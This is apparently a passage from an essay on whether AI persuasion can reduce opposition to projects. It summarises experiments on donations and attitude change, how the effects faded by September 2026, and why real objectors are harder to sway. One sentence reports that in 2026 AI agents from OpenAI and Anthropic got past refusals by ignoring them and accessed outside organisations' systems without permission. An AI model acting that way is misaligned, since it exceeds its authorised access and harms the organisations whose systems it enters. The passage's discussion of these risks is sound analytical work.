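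In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. So the AI could affect what people did as well as what they said they believed, at least when very little money was at stake.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation may still win a signature or a vote if it comes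 at the right moment. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can reduce one kind of friction, but the participants were easier to reach than most people who hold up a project. They had agreed to take part and were paid for their time, and nobody was arguing the other side. A farmer who doesn't want a power line across her land may refuse to read the messages. If she does read them, she can ask a neighbour, a lawyer or another AI for the best objections. Unlike the participants, she also stands to lose something by changing her mind. The experiments therefore don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

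AI agents can also get past a refusal by ignoring it. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed the computer systems of outside organisations without permission.

Institutions can partly defend themselves against persuasion. A planning authority that gave each side 500 words and a week to reply would remove most of the advantage the AI got from writing quickly and at length. But even the restricted AI did as well as coached elite debaters. Few local residents can get a world champion debater to argue their case, while a developer with enough computing power could have copies of the AI answer every objector in the country at once.
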